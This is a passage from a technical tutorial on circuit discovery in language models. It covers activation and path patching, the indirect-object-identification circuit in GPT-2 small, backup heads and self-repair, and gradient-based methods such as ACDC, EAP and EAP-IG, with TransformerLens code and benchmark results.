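The word "said" is the same in both prompts, so any difference at that position must have come from "nurse". The position may only pass that difference along, so the 0.60 there doesn't show that the model forms its association between nurses and women at "said". The 1 in the top row is also uninformative, because it follows from the experiment's design. To find the component that turns an occupation into a gender, if a single one exists, the researcher has to look at the outputs of MLPs and heads between these points.

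The TransformerLens demo of the name task produces a simpler map. In the early layers, restoring the stream at the second mention of the repeated name recovers almost the entire logit difference, and no other position matters. Layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last token. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stand out when each head is patched in turn, and patching their values and attention patterns separately helps to explain why. Restoring their values has a large effect and restoring their patterns has little, so these heads matter because of the information they read at a position, which earlier components put there. The late head 9.9 shows the reverse, so its effect depends on where it attends, which other heads may control.

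To trace that control, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an internal measure, such as a head's attention to one of the names. Another sweep then finds the components that direct that attention. Ordinary patching can't show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or directly while B amplifies the same signal. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it changes one connection at a time.

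In the demo, the first MLP scores highly, while the other MLPs hardly matter. Nanda considers the high score misleading. He suspects that in GPT-2 small the first MLP works as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers use its output to identify each token. It would then score highly on almost any task in which a word changes. His evidence for this is only suggestive, but a high score is still a poor reason to conclude that the first MLP stores a gender association.

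Negative scores, such as those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the name task, are easy to miss if the colour scale starts at zero. Centring the scale on zero and ranking heads by absolute value keeps them visible. Negative heads also make it harder to judge a circuit. If two heads add 3 each to the logit difference and two others subtract 2 and 1, the total is 3, and a "circuit" of one positive head appears to recover all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem.

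### Why scores don't add up

Two scores of 0.4 don't imply that the two components together account for 80% of the behaviour. The simplest reason is that the scores can count the same effect twice. In the invented map, the stream at "nurse" scores 1 entering layer 0 and 0.85 entering layer 4, but both patches restore largely the same information. Similarly, restoring a head restores any later head that depends on it.

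Components can also interact, as in the AND and OR cases. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a test for an earlier component A and a later one B. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A has output u and the researcher fixes B's output at v, with 0 standing for each component's clean output. The interaction is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

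Suppose the clean logit difference is 3. Replacing B's output lowers it to 2, and replacing A's while holding B at its clean output lowers it to 1. If the effects add, replacing both gives 0. If the result is 0.8 instead, T = 0.8 − 1 − 2 + 3 = 0.8, so B's effect shrinks from −1 to −0.2 when A's output is also replaced.

This calculation needs two runs in addition to the single patches, because patching A alone lets B recompute its output and so yields neither Y(u, 0) nor Y(u, v). Kadu and colleagues also work out how much single patches can miss in an idealised case where one number describes each component's output and B responds linearly to A. If the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in the two numbers, it has 10 coefficients, but single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4%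 undetermined.

In practice, interactions may be small. Kadu and colleagues tested name movers in GPT-2 small paired with the heads that steer them. The typical interaction in a run was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, and the largest was 17.4% (both figures are medians across runs). A repeat on 24 new prompts met both of their criteria for a small interaction. However, the experiment fixed the name mover's output, which excluded the main way the earlier heads influence it. It therefore supports adding the effects of outputs that the researcher has fixed, but not adding the scores from an ordinary sweep. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to rounding error.

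Kadu and colleagues couldn't reliably infer the missing runs from single patches. They fitted a cubic model to the single-patch results, and it predicted the interactions with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 logits for assuming no interactions. For a claim about two particular heads, it's far better to run the two extra patches.

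## A worked circuit, indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to trace how the attention heads in GPT-2 small work together on the name task, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads. The team worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Later researchers have retested most parts of the circuit.

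### The prompts and the baseline

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates of this kind and filled them with random names, places and objects, each one token long. Each template has an ABBA version, in which the indirect object comes first, as above, and a BABA version, in which the subject comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…").

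Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject. The indirect object had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, and its average probability was 49%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports 640 errors in 60,000 prompts, or 1.1%, when only the two names are compared. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as wrong if any other word, such as "the", is the top prediction.

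For the corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer. They also used these prompts for mean ablation, with a separate average for each template, because an average over the original prompts would have kept the information that some name occurs twice.

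### Path patching

Path patching changes what one component sends to another without changing its other effects. Suppose head A directly adds 2 to the logit difference and also feeds head B, which adds 3. On the three-name prompt, neither head adds anything.

| Patch in the original run | A's direct contribution | B's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary patch of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
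| Path from A to the output | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Path from A to B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The ordinary patch shows that the model depends on A for the whole logit difference. The two path patches show that 2 of the 5 units come directly from A and the other 3 come from A through B.

Wang and colleagues' procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the three-name prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store its activations.
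3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its three-name output and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that the receiver gets, such as the query of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that input with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run means that the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs in between. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the third run already gives the result. In TransformerLens, with compatibility mode on, this case needs only a hook on each layer:

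```python
def direct_path(layer, head):
    hooks = []
    for i in range(12):
        name = f"blocks.{i}.attn.hook_z"
        def freeze(z, hook, i=i, name=name):
            z = original_cache[name].clone()
            if i == layer:
                z[:, -1, head] = three_name_cache[name][:, -1, head]
            return z
        hooks.append((name, freeze))
    return name_diff(model.run_with_hooks(original, fwd_hooks=hooks))
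```

The two caches come from `run_with_cache`, and `name_diff` returns the " Mary" logit minus the " John" logit at the last position. The result is the new logit difference, so a large fall from the baseline means the head directly promotes the right name.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues first patched the paths from each head to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

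The three helpful heads attend mainly from the final "to" back to "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (the correlation was above 0.81). To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. The two harmful heads also attend to names but lower their logits, so they called them negative name movers. They speculate that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

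Wang and colleagues next asked why name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from "to" back to the second "John", and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They named them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

An S-inhibition head could tell the name movers to avoid the name John, or to avoid the position where John first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals with further prompts. Exchanging the first two names reverses the position but keeps the repeated name, while filling the same pattern with random names keeps only the position. They copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from such prompts into the original run and measured the logit difference:

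| Signal about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, and reversing the name lowers it by about 2. The heads therefore send mostly information about position. Adding words to the start of the prompt had no effect, which suggests that the position is encoded relative to the second "John".

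The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. Path patching into their values identified four main heads that act at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called duplicate-token heads, attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads and attend to the word after it. All four behaved as these labels predict on repeated sequences of random tokens. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts with a different position caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from prompts where only the name differed caused less than 8% of it. The induction heads supply a position here instead of predicting the next word, so a head's best-known function doesn't reliably indicate its role in another task.

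Finally, path patching into the induction heads' keys found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which had the highest scores of all heads for attending to the previous token. The table gives the full circuit, with three weaker heads in brackets.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | second "John" | first "John" |
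| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which kept working normally in these experiments. The model can still do the task if any single MLP other than the first is removed. But removing all the MLPs after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads can't be the whole mechanism.

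If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should do worse when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" on 23.4% of prompts. When the extra sentence was about John, the model preferred "John" on only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The results matched the prediction, though one could have made it without knowing the circuit. The model still preferred "Mary" on more than three quarters of the prompts where both names repeated, which a simple rule of discarding repeated names doesn't explain.

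### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the heads in a set K. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, with a smaller |F(M) − F(C)| indicating a closer match. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56. This figure depends on what replaces the activations of heads outside the circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and the same circuit scores 4.11, above the full model's 3.55.

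A circuit can be faithful and still omit half the mechanism if the model has two identical parts and needs only one of them, as in the OR case. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which kept adding the head that widened the gap most, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09. One of the subsets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit clearly fails this version of the test, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.

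**Minimality** asks whether every head is needed. For each head v there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, for instance, removing 8.10 as well lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. Head 9.0 barely reached it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

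A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup, negative and weaker heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Its faults appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuit. The model then did much better than the small circuit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to promote the right name. Of these, the researchers kept the eight with the largest direct effects that had no other role in the circuit. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest attend to the two names in various other ways. The negative heads also changed. They reduced the logit difference by less than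 before, and head 10.7 began to increase it.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it also happens outside the name task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and also found it in models of other sizes and families. The repair was usually partial. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but left the question open.

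Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Someone who only removed the name movers and saw a 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter, although they are the main heads that write the answer. A small effect can mean either that a component does little or that later components make up for its absence. Comparing the ordinary ablation with a path patch to the output helps distinguish these cases, because the path patch holds later heads fixed. If a head's direct effect is 2 but removing it causes a drop of only 0.3, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.7.

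Finding the backup heads requires a second round of ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method isn't just detecting heads that react to any disturbance. Wang and colleagues' original method, which looks for heads whose direct effect on the answer grows, scored 97% but requires knowing the two candidate answers.

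*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes the compensation partly to backup heads, which copy the right name more, and partly to negative heads, which suppress it less. Head 10.7, a negative head, suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 suppresses it less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup heads work in much the same way. Instead of removing name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they changed their signal gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value on a prompt with the names exchanged (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of each later head:

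E(λ) = a + γλ

A head that switches on only when the name movers fail should show little change at first and then a jump. A straight line with negative γ means that the head works against the name movers even in the intact model, and that ablation removes what it was opposing. Seven of the ten heads tested fitted a straight line, all with negative γ. For head 10.7, γ was −0.89, so taking the signal from normal to neutral raised the head's contribution by 0.89. The next largest value in magnitude was −0.13, for backup head 11.2.

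The result is convincing for head 10.7 but less so for the weaker heads. When the fit left out the unmodified run, two of the seven heads no longer passed, and a layer 8 head that the intervention can't affect began to pass. One of the seven, 11.6, isn't in Wang and colleagues' final circuit.

### Replications and simpler solutions

The main parts of the circuit are easy to rediscover. With only eight prompts, the TransformerLens demo recovers several heads of each main class by direct logit attribution and ordinary patching. Its logit lens shows no sign of the answer until layer 7, and attention layer 9 supplies most of it. The demo's quick search missed the backup heads and several weaker ones. ARENA, a training course in AI safety, uses the circuit for exercises in TransformerLens.

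The demo suggests that a model with one attention layer couldn't do the task, because attending a little to each of two Johns looks the same as attending more to one. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found that it can, at least in a much simpler version. He trained tiny models without MLPs on sequences that contained only three names and two marker tokens. With one head, the model gave each name a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, it was always right. One head mostly adds the vectors for both names, and the other mostly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one:

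(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because the same parts serve many tasks. That is plausible, but his experiment is weak evidence for it. It used only six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which appeared in every training batch. GPT-2 small has to detect the task in varied sentences, where the names aren't in fixed places.

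Larger models may also solve this task differently. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these heads attended to neither name.

### Different circuits for different prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over all templates and both name orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. To explain where each head attends, it splits the head's QK matrix into separate directions and calculates how much each earlier component contributes to the attention through each direction. It then removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions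 become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, wording mattered more, and the circuits formed many smaller groups.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which leads 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts the correct name comes first, so this signal would point to the wrong person. There, 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

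The finding refines the original circuit more than it contradicts it. Franco and colleagues count two circuits as different if the same heads communicate along different directions, which a list of heads can't show. Earlier papers also gave reason to expect some dependence on order. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main S-inhibition signal as turning the name movers' attention away from either the first or the second name, depending on where the subject appears. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two orders in a single pair of prompts.

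The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote each description after seeing text that strongly activates the signal, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their descriptions fit such text better than random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to send a signal.

A single name mover may do several things at once. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits the matrices of individual heads into independent directions and finds that only a few directions in each name mover matter for this task. In a study of pronouns, a head found with two different wordings may therefore be doing something different in each.

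## Searching for circuits faster with gradients

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time. Patching every edge in turn would take 32,491 runs in GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has around a million edges, according to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). At 20 runs a second, testing them all would take about 14 hours for a single batch of prompts.

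### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full model G as the proposed circuit H and works back from the output to the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model. It removes the edge permanently if

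D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC keeps removed edges corrupted in all later tests, which affects the circuit it finds when either of two edges is enough (the OR case). Corrupting either edge alone has no effect, so ACDC removes the one it tests first. Corrupting the second edge then does have an effect, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism, and the order of the tests determines which half. Conmy and colleagues found that this order changed the result in one of their experiments.

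They tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had traced by hand. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all in the published circuit. For the name task, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed the negative name movers. Lowering τ to 0.00398 recovered them, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

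When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not recover the negative heads at any threshold. Corrupting a harmful head raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes it. Agreement with the published circuit also fell, from 0.87 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the year task, it fell from 0.85 to 0.46 when they replaced KL divergence with the difference in probability between right and wrong years. The logit difference is a good default for single patches, but KL divergence is safer for ACDC.

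The nine-head run took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU, with 50 prompts and no separate edges for queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Because each test depends on the earlier removals, the tests can't all run at once, even with extra hardware.

### Attribution patching

Nanda proposed a much cheaper approach in 2023, called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the measure. Let L be the measure, such as the logit difference, and e an activation that changes from e_clean to e_corr. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

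L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

so the estimated effect of the patch is the change in the activation times the gradient. Suppose that a head writes (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 3) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The activation changes by (−1, 2), and the estimate is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. Corrupting this head should therefore lower the logit difference by about 0.9.

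The two forward passes, one per prompt, give the activations. A single backward pass from the clean run gives the gradient with respect to every activation in the model, because backpropagation computes all these gradients on its way to the input. Three passes are therefore enough for any number of estimates.

The code below estimates the effect of corrupting each head in layer 7, with the same `clean`, `corrupted_cache` and `logit_diff` as before:

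```python
torch.set_grad_enabled(True)
name = "blocks.7.attn.hook_z"
saved = {}

def keep_gradient(z, hook):
    z.retain_grad()
    saved["z"] = z
    return z

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, keep_gradient)]):
    logit_diff(model(clean)).backward()

z = saved["z"]
change = corrupted_cache[name] - z.detach()
estimate = (change * z.grad).sum(dim=(0, 1, 3))   # one number per head
```

A linear approximation is more accurate for small changes in activations, so the estimates tend to be more accurate for the output of one head than for the whole residual stream.

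Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so corrupting only the edge from u to v adds z′_u − z_u to the input of v, where z_u and z′_u are the clean and corrupted outputs of u. The score of the edge is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

This is edge attribution patching, or EAP. The same gradient serves every edge into v, so each further edge costs only a dot product.

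EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Choosing a circuit depends mainly on ranking the most important edges correctly, so large errors for other edges may do little harm. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the results further, and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination.

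### When the gradient is zero

Attribution patching can miss an effect because it relies on the slope at one point. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), where a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value changes the output from 1 to 0. But the output is flat at a = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and attribution patching estimates no effect.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) addressed this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. With five evenly spaced steps from the corrupted value to the clean one, a takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6.

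| Method | Gradient used | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patch | none | −1 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | 1 | −3 |
| Average of those two gradients | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Five steps | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Ten steps | 0.3 | −0.9 |

In a language model, the method (EAP-IG) blends the token embeddings x and x′ of the clean and corrupted prompts and runs the model on each blend:

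(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, though three steps worked nearly as well. A variant blends the activations inside the model instead of the embeddings. It has to treat the layers separately, so its running time also grows with the model's depth.

EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as the measure. In the clean run, the divergence from the clean output is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and EAP scores every edge 0. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients on the blended inputs.

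Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness with all edges outside the circuit corrupted. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six. Both exceeded 0.8 on a gender-bias task, but EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher on matching capitals to countries. For subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits did not work at all with fewer than 1,000 edges. On the name task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching soon passed 0.8.

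Gradients can also vanish inside attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value. Lowering the attention score of one position moves attention to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged, so both positions appear unimportant, although lowering both scores would change the output. The paper's method, GIM, recalculates the softmax with a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads attention more widely and preserves some of the gradient.

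GIM also corrects double counting. Suppose a query and a key both depend on an input X = 3, with weights 4 and 5. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero changes it by 180. The gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, and GIM halves it to 180.

### From edge scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest scores, but these may not form a path from input to output. Suppose that the budget is two edges and the scores are:

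| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input → A | 0.8 |
| A → output | 0.1 |
| Input → B | 0.3 |
| B → output | 0.4 |

The top two edges are input → A and B → output. A's signal doesn't reach the output, and B receives nothing from the clean prompt, so neither edge is useful. In Hanna and colleagues' agreement task, removing such edges left nothing of EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

Their greedy alternative starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. In the example, it adds B → output and then input → B, which form a complete path. This guarantees that every component leads to the output, but some may still have no incoming edge.

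Both procedures should rank edges by absolute score. Keeping only the edges that help would make the circuit perform better but would leave out components such as the negative name movers, which are part of how the model behaves.

There is no standard size for a circuit. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) instead keeps 1,000 edges in every model so that differences in size do not distort its comparisons. It also repeats the analysis with fewer edges and does not treat the results as complete circuits. A fixed size suits comparisons between models, while a faithfulness target is better for explaining one model's behaviour. The faithfulness test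 should use prompts held out from the search. In larger models, this test can take longer than the search, as it did for Hanna and colleagues.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test for these methods. Its circuit track covers the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It uses 11 combinations of these tasks with four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Anyone can submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden prompts.

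To avoid choosing one circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness f at ten sizes k, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combines the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If f is 1.5 for half of the range and 0.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. CMD is the better score for a study of bias, because a circuit more biased than the model doesn't explain the model.

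These are some of the CMD scores from the original paper:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Names, Llama | Colours, Gemma | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Actual edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
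| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both scores. Actual patching did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it takes so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts. Actual patching also tests each edge separately, so it can misjudge what happens when thousands of edges change together.

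A method can get a very low CMD even if its small circuits are poor. Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with less than 2% of the edges account for only 2% of the score. A method whose circuits were useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.034. This may be why EAP scores 0.03 on the name task in GPT-2, although Hanna and colleagues found that its small circuits reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6. For a circuit small enough to study, the faithfulness at that size is a better guide than the overall score.

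Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best CPR scores came from averaging three versions of EAP with a method that learns which edges to remove. For names in GPT-2, this combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR this far above 1 means the circuits' outputs favor the right name much more strongly than the full model's do.

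Another team calculated EAP-IG scores on repeated random samples of the prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It also replaced greedy selection with an optimisation program. This gave very low CMD scores on several tasks, including 0.01 for names in Qwen, but 0.45 for the colour questions in Llama, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results yet on the circuit track, measured on the public test prompts. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scored about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. For a new project, EAP-IG with blended inputs is still a sensible starting point because it is fast and has done well on many combinations of model and task.

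### Prompts that use different mechanisms

All these methods normally average each edge's score over the dataset before building a circuit. An edge that scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest then gets the same average as one that scores 0.5 on every prompt, and an edge that scores 1 on half and −1 on the rest averages 0.

Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit can have high faithfulness and still have this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for circuits for addition and for a task that asks which object is in which box. They then ran the search on a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. Each circuit kept the top 5% of edges.

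| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so it is mostly two mechanisms combined. It is also large, with 50,000 edges (5% of a million).

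The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. A one-way result is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other or the two may overlap. The failures in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and they fit Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small handles the two name orders differently.

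Their proposal, data-driven circuit discovery, adds a step before the search:

1. Calculate the edge scores for each prompt separately.
2. Group prompts with similar patterns of important edges, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Run an existing method such as EAP-IG on each group.

In datasets that mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The evidence within tasks is weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, clustering largely separated the two versions, and it produced circuits that clearly worked on different versions in four pairs, compared with two for random grouping. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many clusters to look for, which a researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know.

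Clustering can suggest subgroups of prompts, but it can't establish that the model uses different mechanisms for them. Even without clustering, it is easy to keep the scores for each prompt. In a study of pronouns, the researcher could check whether prompts about nurses and engineers depend on the same edges before averaging their scores.

### Running the searches in TransformerLens

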